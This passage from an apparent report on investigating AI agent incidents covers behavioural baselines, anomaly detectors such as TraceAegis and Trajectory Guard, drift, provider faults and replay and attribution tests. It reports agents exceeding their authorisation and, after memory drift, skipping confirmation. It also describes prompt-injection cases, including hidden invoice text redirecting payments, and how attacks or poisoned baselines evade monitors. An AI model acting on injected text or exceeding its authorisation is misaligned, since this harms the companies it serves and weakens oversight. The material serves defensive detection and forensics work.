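The score is about 15 times higher, almost entirely because of one step. Whether 2.14 is high enough for an alert depends on how past runs scored. The company could set the threshold so that only 1% of past runs exceeded it. If the agent does something it has never done before, the estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined. Analysts usually avoid this by giving every possible step at least a small probability.

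Averaging can hide a single bad step in a long run. If a run of 30 steps has 29 with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.002, its score is only about 0.31. The unlikely step contributes 6.215 before averaging, however long the run is, so it is worth recording the most unusual step as well as the average.

#### An attack that keeps the normal score

Suppose the company's payment tool takes the account number as an argument. A thief uses hidden text to instruct the agent to pay the invoice to a different account. The agent opens the invoice, looks up the supplier and schedules the payment, as usual. The probabilities are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is still 0.14, because the formula includes the tools and their order but not the account number.

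To catch this, the baseline has to include the arguments, for example by multiplying each step's probability by the probability of its arguments, given the tool and the task. Whether the account number matches the one on file for that supplier is a better feature than the raw number, which is new for every new supplier. If the number matched in 998 of 1,000 past payments, a mismatch has a probability of 0.002. The last step's probability then falls from 0.9 to 0.0018, and the run's score rises to about 2.22.

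This check is reliable only if the agent couldn't have changed the account on file. In the original theft, the agent changed Marlow Paper's record before making the payment, so the account number in the payment matched the one in the database. The comparison should use a copy of the supplier records made before the run and stored where the agent can't edit it. The third condition of independence therefore applies to reference data as well as to the baseline.

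### TraceAegis

TraceAegis, a research system from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, learns the order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions in which the agent makes them. It uses only gateway records, because an agent's instructions and reasoning are often confidential. Using these records meets the first condition of independence, and learning from earlier normal runs helps with the second.

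Liu and colleagues explain the method with an agent that helps patients find the right hospital department. The agent looks up keywords for the patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then calls a tool for each relevant department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call them in either order. A baseline that stored only complete sequences might wrongly flag the less common order.

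TraceAegis avoids this by arranging the tools in levels. The keyword search is at the top, the analysis is below it, and the departments share a level because their order doesn't matter. It then splits each run into short units that go down through the levels, such as "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics" and "keywords, analysis, psychiatry".

Next, a language model summarises the conditions for each type of unit. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule becomes "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics". When a new run arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether its units have appeared before, and flags the run if they haven't. If they have, it checks the conditions. An agent that called a department before looking up any symptoms would fail the first check because its steps were out of order. An agent that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear,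 nose and throat department would pass the first check but fail the second.

#### The benchmark

To test the system, the researchers built a benchmark with two simulated agents, the hospital agent and one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each has 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal runs, abnormal user requests or malicious tool responses produced malicious sequences that don't appear in the normal runs. The other half use familiar sequences in the wrong circumstances, after small changes to a normal request or tool response.

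The researchers ran TraceAegis with five language models and compared it with the same models judging the runs without it. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged runs that were abnormal) and recall (the share of abnormal runs that the system flagged), with 1 being a perfect score.

| Model | Hospital, model alone | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
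|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis did better with every model, and the improvement was largest in runs where a familiar sequence hid the problem. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 148 of the 150 such runs for the hospital agent, while the model alone caught 113.

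The published precision, recall and accuracy imply how often TraceAegis flagged normal runs. With DeepSeek-V3, this false positive rate was about 3% for the hospital agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. With the much smaller Gemma model, it was about 22% for the purchasing agent, which is too high for a company that processes thousands of requests.

When runs were not split into units, the F1 score for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499. In one example, the system merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single rule that omitted the oncology visit from its final step. Removing the conditions lowered the score only to 0.892.

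#### A test inside a company

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a working agent that searches for security flaws in software. The agent normally works in five stages: it collects context, prepares the material, retrieves and analyses code, checks its findings by running the code, and writes a report. The company's internal testers created 140 abnormal sequences, and TraceAegis caught 132 of them (94.3%). That figure does not cover false alarms.

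In one attack, the testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. After reading the file, the agent wrote its report before checking the findings. The instructions also replaced a normal link to code with a script, and the agent ran the script, which opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected both the reversed order of the stages and the changed argument, although the file contained no obviously malicious text.

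TraceAegis might catch the white line in Marlow Paper's invoice, depending on what the payment agent had done before. If the agent had never changed bank details while paying an invoice, the update would be an unfamiliar unit and TraceAegis should flag it. But if some earlier runs contained genuine notices that suppliers had changed banks, the learned condition might be "a notice of new bank details leads to an update", which the thief's forged notice would satisfy. A declared rule that staff must phone the supplier would still catch the forgery.

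### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) is another learned baseline, but it represents runs as numbers instead of readable rules. Advani first tried a simpler approach, in which a small language model turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and standard anomaly detectors looked at the average of these embeddings. None of the detectors had an F1 score above 0.69. Averaging diluted the unusual steps, much as it does in the 30-step example above, and discarded the order of the steps.

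The final system has two parts. One turns the task into 128 numbers, and the other reads the steps in order and turns the whole run into another 128. During training, the system learns to place each run close to its own task and far from other tasks. It also tries to reconstruct the original steps from the run's 128 numbers, which should be easier when the steps follow a familiar pattern. The training objective combines the two errors:

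*L* = *L*(task match) + 0.5 × *L*(reconstruction)

A poor match suggests that the agent followed the wrong plan for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the plan itself makes little sense. In a separate test, using both gave an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

Advani trained the system on 5,752 normal runs from two public collections, which include tasks in banking and telecoms. GPT-5 created abnormal runs for testing by adding one to three wrong steps to normal ones. In one example, a telecoms customer wanted to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and move a business line to a new provider. The altered run also included steps to search for new apps to download and check for scheduled maintenance on a phone mast.

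In a test on 1,000 normal and 836 altered runs, Trajectory Guard caught 91% of the altered runs with 94% precision, which implies it flagged about 5% of the normal ones. It took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while language models used as judges took 557 to 892 milliseconds. One of those judges, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate than Trajectory Guard. A company could use Trajectory Guard on every run and send only the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate judge.

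Advani then tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The runs also came from agents that were not in the training data, so some may have been flagged only because they were unfamiliar.

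Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 wrote the abnormal steps in the main test, which Advani acknowledges risks circularity. An unwanted search for apps is also easier to spot than an attack that uses the right tools with one wrong account number, because the wrong number would presumably change the embedding very little. The F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, and coding agents can make hundreds of calls.

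Trajectory Guard doesn't guarantee independence either. Some of the agent runs it was trained on are lists of plain-language commands rather than calls recorded by a gateway. If a company gave it the agent's own account of its steps, the check would be based on whatever errors and omissions that account contained.

### How many companies have a baseline

*Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports a survey that the security company Abnormal AI published on 5 November 2026, in which 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for AI agents' activity. According to Pogorelec, about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing and maintaining such baselines.

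That leaves only about one in seven in the middle, an odd distribution for a difficult technical task. Respondents may have had different things in mind. Listing the systems an agent normally logs in to is fairly easy, but describing its tool calls and arguments for each task is much harder.

Other answers also seem to conflict. About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts than from people. Yet 76.2% reported keeping baselines for users' logins, while only roughly half reported keeping them for AI agents, and a similar share for service accounts. These figures are security teams' opinions of their own work, and the survey didn't test whether any of the baselines could detect an attack.

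Abnormal AI sells behavioural baselines, so it benefits from a finding that many customers lack them, though that doesn't make the 46% wrong. Its website advertises baselines for "every user, application, and agent", and *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company launched a product called AI Agent Security in October, a month before the survey came out.

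A company without a baseline may still be able to build one after an incident if its gateway kept earlier records. If the payment agent processes 10,000 invoices a year and the gateway keeps records for 30 days, responders would have about 820 earlier invoices to examine. If the agent normally updated a supplier's record twice per 1,000 invoices, they would expect to find one or two such updates. That would be enough to show that the updates were rare, but not to estimate how rare. With only seven days of records, they would probably find none.

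## Why a departure from the baseline does not reveal its cause

Suppose the payment agent's company has a good baseline, which flags the change to Marlow Paper's bank account. The responders now know that the agent did something it rarely does. They don't know whether the cause was the white line, the bug in the search tool or a bad choice by the model, because all three lead to the same rare update and the same score.

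Warning signs don't reveal their cause either, according to Hirschberg (2026), in *How to Tell If Your AI Agent Has Been Compromised*. Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells monitoring for agents. A jump in database reads could come from a thief collecting data or from an agent handling an unusually large customer request. An unfamiliar tool call could be abuse or the result of a model update that changed how the agent divides up a task. *DriftGuard* (2026), which measures how an agent's memory affects its behaviour, scores changed actions separately from changed outcomes because a new plan may not affect security or the task.

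### A million runs

A hypothetical company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a year. An attacker directs the agent in 10 of them, and the agent malfunctions in another 1,000. The remaining 998,990 are healthy. The table shows the results if the baseline flags 95% of the compromised runs, 60% of the malfunctions and 1% of the healthy runs.

| Type of run | Runs | Share flagged | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
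|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| Malfunctioning | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 5.7% |
| Healthy | 998,990 | 1% | 9,990 | 94.2% |

The company gets about 10,600 alerts, and only about one in 1,100 is a compromise. The detector misses just one compromise in 20, but compromises are so rare that the small percentage of false alarms swamps them. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

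P(compromise | alert) = (0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.60 + 0.99899 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0009

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alert by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to computer security and argued that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness.

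The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to have stopped caring about them by that point. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. TraceAegis has a false alarm rate of about 3% at best, so it would flag about 30,000 of every million healthy runs.

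For agents, reducing false alarms solves only part of the problem. If the company in the example cut its false positive rate to one in 100,000, alerts from healthy runs would fall from 9,990 to about 10. But only 1.5% of the remaining 620 alerts would be compromises, and nearly all the others would be malfunctions. Alerts are raised for 95% of compromises but also for 60% of malfunctions, so an alert multiplies the odds of a compromise over a malfunction by only about 1.6. That lowers the number of malfunctions per compromise from 100 among all runs to 63 among flagged runs.

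These numbers are invented, and compromises could outnumber malfunctions at a company that attackers target heavily. Even there, the alert would change the odds between the two by only a factor of 1.6, far less than finding the new account number in hidden text would. Axelsson acknowledged that treating detection as a yes-or-no decision was a simplification, since there are many kinds of intrusion. With agents, the cause may also be a malfunction rather than an intrusion.

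One way to address the base-rate problem is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal. For example, a company could investigate only after an agent triggers two alerts on the same kind of task. If alerts on healthy runs were independent, the probability of two in a row would be 0.01%.

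Waiting for a departure to repeat before acting on it would remove many false alarms but few malfunctions, which tend to recur. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents the same tasks four times under normal conditions. On tasks where an agent exceeded its authorisation at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. A repeated departure is therefore not a sign of an attacker. Waiting would also have been a poor policy for Marlow Paper's invoice, because only one alert came before the money left.

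### Variation between healthy runs

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an agent can do the same task differently each time. Yagubyan (2026) measured this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request, so the differences came from the models.

One measure compares the order of the tools in two runs:

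similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer run)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one tool call. If the payment agent opens an invoice, looks up the supplier and pays in one run, and does the same in another but also searches its email, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Another measure is the share of argument values that two runs have in common. The average was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments, so agents usually followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently.

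Most of the variation in arguments, such as a differently worded search, was harmless. Variation in arguments was not significantly linked to whether the agent did the task correctly, but consistency in tool order was. When tool order was highly consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. Yagubyan tested no attacks, however, so a company still needs to check account numbers, though it can probably ignore the wording of searches.

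An agent's success can vary as much as its procedure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. With one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small differences grew into different strategies.

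In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Chance alone could explain the difference, but a responder with only those two records might look for an attacker or a recent update.

Narrower tasks reduce this variation. Argument consistency was 0.52 when Yagubyan used vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clearer tasks. The wording of the task mattered more than the choice of model. The company could ask the payment agent to pay a list of invoices to the accounts already on file, instead of telling it to "deal with this week's invoices". Healthy runs would then trigger fewer alerts, and an unnecessary change of bank details would be easier to notice.

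If an agent has narrow tasks, a departure from its baseline would stand out just as much if a bug in the search tool caused it as if an attacker did. Narrower tasks therefore don't help to distinguish a malfunction from a compromise, and they make the agent less flexible.

Yagubyan also suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with those of a reference run, because 60% of the differences began there. This check would catch the white line, which changes the agent's second call, but would miss an injection on the thirtieth web page of a long research task.

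### Updates and drift

A baseline can also go out of date. Suppose the company rewrites the payment agent's instructions so that it checks every supplier's address before paying. Every run then contains a step that used to be rare. A new model or tool can have a similar effect. Responders who still use the old baseline will get alerts about the update instead of the incident.

A versioned baseline avoids this. The company records the model, instructions and tools behind each set of runs, and starts a new baseline when any of them changes. But each new baseline starts empty. If the company processes 10,000 invoices a year and changes something every two weeks, each version covers only about 385 invoices. At the usual rate of two bank detail updates per 1,000 invoices, there is a 46% chance that a version's records contain none, in which case the next genuine update would look unprecedented.

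Hirschberg also uses the deployment record to identify the cause. A change in behaviour that matches a specific update is probably harmless, but one that nothing in the record explains is suspicious. Hirschberg then looks for a chain of events leading from an input to an action and then to harm, and treats a change as an attack if it forms such a chain and no deployment explains it. Because attackers can time their work to coincide with an update, Hirschberg recommends checking that the update explains the particular change as well as matching its date.

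These checks are sensible, but they don't rule out a malfunction. If the model copied the old account number from Marlow Paper's outdated template, there would be a clear chain from the invoice to the update to the lost money, and no deployment would explain it. Under these rules it would be classified as a confirmed attack, although nobody attacked the agent. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives another example, in which someone asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reasonably starts by searching customer records, but the task could end in a data leak without any attacker.

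Agents can also change when nobody has updated them. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, point out that even if the model stays the same, an agent keeps compressing its history, adding to its memory and revising stored facts. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how saved user preferences can alter tool calls in tasks where the preferences don't apply.

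*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) follows the agent OpenClaw through 24 rounds of ordinary-looking messages. One message asked it to recommend vendors with less hedging. Over the session, the agent saved notes that made it less likely to ask for confirmation and more willing to act by default. If staff kept telling the payment agent not to bother them with small mismatches, it might eventually overwrite Marlow Paper's record. A versioned baseline would account for this only if the company also treated each change to the agent's memory as a new version, and memory may change every day.

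#### Two studies of agent drift

Researchers often call such gradual change "agent drift". *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) modelled it in 847 simulated multi-agent workflows in office automation, finance and compliance. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as its baseline. Rath combined 12 measures, including the choice of tools and their arguments, into a stability score with a maximum of 1. The score fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Projected task success was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted.

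These figures come from a simulation and depend on Rath's assumptions, so they are not evidence that a working agent will deteriorate after 73 interactions. *Inherited Goal Drift* gives some reason to expect less drift, at least in an agent's goals. It found recent models largely robust in a simulated stock-trading environment, even under adversarial pressure, though this robustness was brittle.

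Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, use "drift" for the effect of an attack. They had seven models act as financial advisers for ten users over 23 steps. Each session ran once with clean market data and once with manipulated data that made risky stocks look safe and safe stocks look risky. To measure drift, they compared the two lists of recommended stocks at each step:

drift = 0.7 × difference in order + 0.3 × difference in which stocks appear

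With manipulated data, the average drift ranged from 0.27 to 0.67 across models, and 65–93% of turns included a stock that was too risky for the user. But so did 46–78% of turns with clean data, partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from. A risky recommendation was therefore weak evidence of manipulation. A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, so a company that monitored only quality would have missed the attack.

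Wu and colleagues also repeated the clean sessions, and models accessed through a provider's interface drifted by 0.174 to 0.230 even though nothing had changed. The full attack caused considerably more drift, but when the researchers manipulated only the news headlines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted by 0.176. An attack can therefore stay within an agent's normal variation, where a behavioural baseline will not distinguish it from a healthy run.

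Rath's drift is gradual and needs no attacker, while the drift in Wu and colleagues' study began as soon as the data changed. An alert for "drift" could mean either kind. A later version of Wu and colleagues' study, *Sell Me This Stock*, recommends checking the agent's advice against data that the agent can't influence. For the payment agent, this could be the protected copy of the supplier records. The check would reveal a wrong account number, but not who was responsible for it.

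### Faults at the model provider

A company that rents its model may see a change in its agents' behaviour that its own deployment record does not show. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case from August and September 2025, when three separate bugs affected its Claude models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. This initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

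On 25 August, a faulty setting made some Anthropic models occasionally produce out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. Another bug arose when new code for choosing the next piece of text exposed a compiler fault, which sometimes made the software discard the most probable option. The fault could depend on unrelated details, such as which operations had just run or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A fault like this could in principle change a digit in an account number, although Anthropic mentions no such case.

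A customer investigating a strange tool call from 31 August would have found no update of its own that explained it, so the change would have looked suspicious under Hirschberg's rule. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public incident notices, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes. The technical explanation was available by 17 September, more than two weeks after the call, and some customers' logs might have expired by then.

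#### Comparing agents that share a model

One way to detect a provider fault is to compare agents that use the same model. If the payment agent, the customer support agent and the coding agent all start making odd mistakes on the same morning, the provider is a more likely cause than an invoice that only one of them read.

But a provider fault may not affect every agent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing. The bugs also affected cloud platforms differently. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

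Suppose a company has ten agents, and each independently has a 16% chance of being stuck on a bad server. If one agent is affected, there is a 21% chance that the other nine are not. If the risk is 0.8%, as it was for requests in early August, the chance that the other nine are unaffected rises to 93%. A provider fault could therefore still be the cause when only one agent behaves oddly.

If several agents change at the same time, the cause could still be an attack. They could all have read the same malicious email, used the same poisoned tool, or run on the same backdoored model. A company with only one agent has no others to compare it with.

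#### Test tasks on a schedule

A company can also give its agent the same test tasks regularly. Every night, a copy of the payment agent could process 50 invented invoices ten times each, with a dummy connection in place of the bank. The company knows that these invoices contain no hidden instructions, so if the results change, the cause is probably something the copy shares with the live agent, such as the model, instructions, tools or provider's servers.

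Single runs are unreliable, so using many tasks and repeating each one matters. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran its whole benchmark three times with each of two models, and the overall success rates had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times independently and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect a change of a given size.

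If the payment agent normally fails 5% of its tests, the company should expect about 25 failures in 500 runs. Chance alone would typically change that number by about five from night to night. A provider fault that affected 0.8% of runs would add at most four failures, which the company could easily mistake for chance. If a fault affected 16% of runs and half of those failed, there would be almost 40 extra failures, which would be hard to miss.

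Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems its users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Testers can therefore learn more by comparing the steps the agent takes in each test, as well as whether it finishes the task. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Steady test results make a general fault less likely, but they don't point to an attack. If the invented invoices include neither an outdated template nor a white line, the agent will pass the tests whichever of the two caused the loss. It will also pass if a backdoor in the model responds only to an order number that the tests don't contain. If the test copy starts with an empty memory, the tests won't reveal a false note in the live agent's memory. Running the tests with and without the live agent's saved notes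 would help, although a difference would show only that the notes affected the results, not who caused them.

### A baseline that includes the attack

If a company collects its baseline after an attacker has compromised the agent, the attack becomes part of the baseline. Axelsson listed a related weakness of anomaly detection, in which an attacker could train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

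Suppose a thief plants a note in the payment agent's memory that makes it change suppliers' bank details more often. The company then builds a baseline from 1,000 cases in which the agent opened an invoice, and in 50 of them the agent's next step was to update a supplier's record. The estimated probability of that step is now 0.05 instead of 0.002, and its contribution to a run's score before averaging falls from 6.2 to 3.0. A change that would have triggered an alert before may no longer do so. If the company removes the note and the agent stops making the changes, its healthy behaviour could look abnormal.

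An attacker can distort a self-updating baseline, even one that was clean at the start, by increasing the number of changes slowly enough that each week looks much like the last. Gradual changes in the agent's memory can have the same effect without an attacker, so an unusual pattern in the baseline isn't proof of a compromise.

Keeping old versions of the baseline helps with both problems. Before adopting a new version, the company can compare it with the previous one and ask why updates to bank details have risen from two to 50 per 1,000 invoices. It can also compare the new version with the agent's results on the fixed test tasks.

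Neither comparison helps if the agent was compromised from the start. A developer might have hidden a hostile sentence in a tool's description before the company installed it, or the model might have had a backdoor before the company first ran it. The company would then have no baseline from before the compromise, and its first test results would come from an already compromised agent. Checking the update against the written rule about phoning the supplier would still flag it.

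## Finding out whether outside text caused the action

Records can show that the payment agent changed Marlow Paper's bank account, and a baseline can show that it rarely makes such changes. To find out why it made this one, responders can rerun the agent on the same invoice as often as they like, changing one thing at a time.

### The replay test

In a replay test, responders run the agent again with one part of its context removed or changed, to see whether the action still occurs. To test the white line in the invoice, they would:

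1. Restore the context as it stood when the agent opened the invoice, with the same model version, instructions, tool descriptions and saved notes.
2. Connect the agent to a sandbox, an isolated set of tools that returns the recorded results and cannot reach the real database or bank.
3. Decide in advance what counts as the action, such as an attempt to enter the new account number in Marlow Paper's record.
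4. Run the agent 20 times with the context unchanged and 20 times without the white line.
5. Compare the two counts.

Healthy runs vary, so a single rerun of each kind would prove little. Here are two invented results:

| | Updates with the white line | Updates without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Case B | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Case A is strong evidence that the line caused the update. If the line made no difference, the chance that all 14 updates would fall among the 20 runs that included it is about 1.7 in a million.

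The zero is less exact than it looks. An agent that made the update 14% of the time without the line would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 20 runs. But even at that rate, the line would be the likelier explanation. If the line never prevents an update, the share of updates that would not have happened without it is:

share = 1 − (rate without the line / rate with the line)

With rates of 14% and 70%, the share is 80%. With the observed rate of zero, it is 100%.

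In Case B, the same formula gives only 7%, and the 27 updates split 14 to 13, as evenly as an odd number can. The line was evidently not needed. It may still have had some effect, because with so few runs the true difference could be anywhere from about −24 to +34 percentage points. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take roughly 670 runs of each kind.

The model could hardly guess a bank account number, so if it entered the same one in Case B's 13 runs without the white line, the number must be somewhere else in the context. It could be printed on Marlow Paper's old template, which would point to a malfunction, or it could be in a note that the thief planted in the agent's memory three weeks earlier. So the white line isn't the only cause in Case B, but the thief could still be responsible.

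A third possible result is no updates in either set of runs, which wouldn't show that the line was harmless. If the line triggered an update in only 2% of runs, the responders would have a 67% chance of seeing none in 20 runs, and they would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### When the past cannot be restored

A replay can only test the agent that responders can rebuild. If the provider has retired the model, responders have to use another version, which may respond differently to the same text. For example, a replay on Fable 5.1 alone would have missed all the successful attacks in Anthropic's September tests, because they worked only on an older model. Responders may also be unable to recreate a temporary fault on the provider's servers.

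The outside world may also have changed by the time of the replay. Somebody may have corrected Marlow Paper's record, or a thief who planted text on a web page may have deleted it. Recorded tool results solve this only while the agent repeats its original calls. If it makes a new search, the sandbox has to supply a made-up answer, and the replay no longer reproduces the incident from that point. Stopping each run at the first attempted update minimises this divergence.

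The starting point also matters. Suppose the responders restore the context from just before the update, after the agent has written "New bank details received from supplier". If they delete only the white line, the agent's own sentence still contains the thief's message, and the agent may make the update anyway. They have to either remove everything the agent wrote after reading the line or start from before it opened the invoice.

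### Harmless text can also be the cause

Case A shows that outside text caused the update, but an honest supplier could have written that text. If the agent had overwritten the record because of Marlow Paper's old template, deleting the old bank details from it would also stop the updates, since the agent would have no number to copy. The result could again be 14 and 0 even though there was no attacker.

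Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces the answer to a joke comment on Reddit that was in the model's context. Without the comment, the model presumably wouldn't have given this advice, but the commenter was joking with other people, not trying to manipulate the model.

The responders can narrow this down by testing more versions of the invoice. They could replace the white line with an ordinary sentence of the same length, to check whether the extra text alone affects the model. They could also keep the account number but delete the instruction to update the record. If the updates stop, the agent was following the instruction. If they continue, the agent probably overwrites the record whenever the details don't match, a fault the company needs to fix regardless of who wrote the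 line.

A backdoor is harder to diagnose. If the trigger is a certain order number, deleting it from a legitimate invoice would stop the updates. Few other methods would reveal the trigger, but responders would have to think of testing something that looks so harmless. Even then, they would not know whether somebody had planted it.

### Several passages acting together

Deleting one passage at a time can fail when an attacker repeats the instruction. *TracLLM* gives the example of a question about when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage contains an instruction to answer "April 22, 2025", and another states that date as a fact. Either passage is enough to produce the answer, so deleting one changes very little, and neither appears to be the cause.

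Testing each passage alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose the answer is that Alice is taller than Charlie, because one passage says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage supports the answer by itself, so testing them separately would miss both.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with both problems by testing passages in many combinations. Imagine adding the passages to an empty context one by one, in a random order, and noting how much each raises the probability of the output. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

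value of passage *i* = average of [P(output | earlier passages and *i*) − P(output | earlier passages)]

With 200 passages, the number of possible orders is astronomical. Even an estimate from a random sample takes many runs of the model.

TracLLM reduces the work by searching in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it divides them into ten groups of 20 and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the halves, then repeats this until each group is a single passage, which takes about six rounds. TracLLM also averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. A passage may matter only when a particular other passage is present, so including the many uninformative contributions would dilute its score.

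*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these repeated tests by using attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly each piece of input feeds into each piece of output. It averages only the five highest-weighted tokens (words or parts of words) in each passage, because the useful weights sit on a few words and a simple average over the whole passage works poorly. Several malicious passages can also dilute one another's weights, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages, which makes competing passages appear together less often.

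They compared these methods on long documents in which they had planted the same malicious instruction five times. They cut each document into 100-word passages and used each method to find the five passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. The table gives the results for one set of documents, which average about 11,000 words.

| Method | Malicious passages found | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
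| Remove one passage at a time | 13% | 192 seconds |
| Test each passage alone | 77% | 4 seconds |
| Ask the model which passages it used | 17% | 2 seconds |
| Shapley values (estimated) | 55% | 456 seconds |
| TracLLM | 77% | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 81% | 22 seconds |

No method could reach 100%, because the planted text often spread over more than five passages. Removing one passage at a time, the simplest replay test, found 13% to 18% across the three sets of documents. Testing each passage alone did well because every copy of the instruction worked by itself. When two different passages had to work together, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found 98% of them.

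Asking the model was nearly as bad as removing single passages, at least with the small model in this test. An attacker can also inject an instruction to cite the wrong passage, which is another reason not to rely on the agent's answer to determine the cause.

#### Ranking first, then replaying

Responders can use a ranking to decide what to remove in a replay test. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues planted three malicious passages and tried six styles of prompt injection, which succeeded between 57% and 86% of the time. After they removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, the success rate fell to between 1% and 3%. Removing several suspect passages together avoids the problem of repeated instructions, and responders can then put the passages back one at a time.

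AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide, but an open model can be used instead. When GPT-5 produced the wrong answers and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B ranked the passages, removing the top-ranked ones cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Measuring that drop required running GPT-5 again without those passages. If the original model is no longer available, investigators can use an open model to find suspect passages but can't confirm that they caused the action.

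One demonstration of AttnTrace closely resembles the white line case. Researchers had GPT-4o mini review a research paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search the 18,350 words of text and ranked the passage with the instruction first.

These methods always return five passages when set to return five, whether or not anyone attacked the agent. With the outdated template, the old bank details would probably rank first. The ranking measures only influence, so responders still have to read the passages and find out who wrote them.

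*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks specifically for injected text. It splits the suspect material into segments that each make sense alone, identifies those that contain injected instructions, and then finds any data the attacker added to go with them. The paper reports accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method. PromptLocate should be less likely than a general ranking to wrongly flag an old template. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that it would not work against false information that contains no instruction, such as an invoice with a thief's account number printed on it.

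### MELON removes the user's task instead

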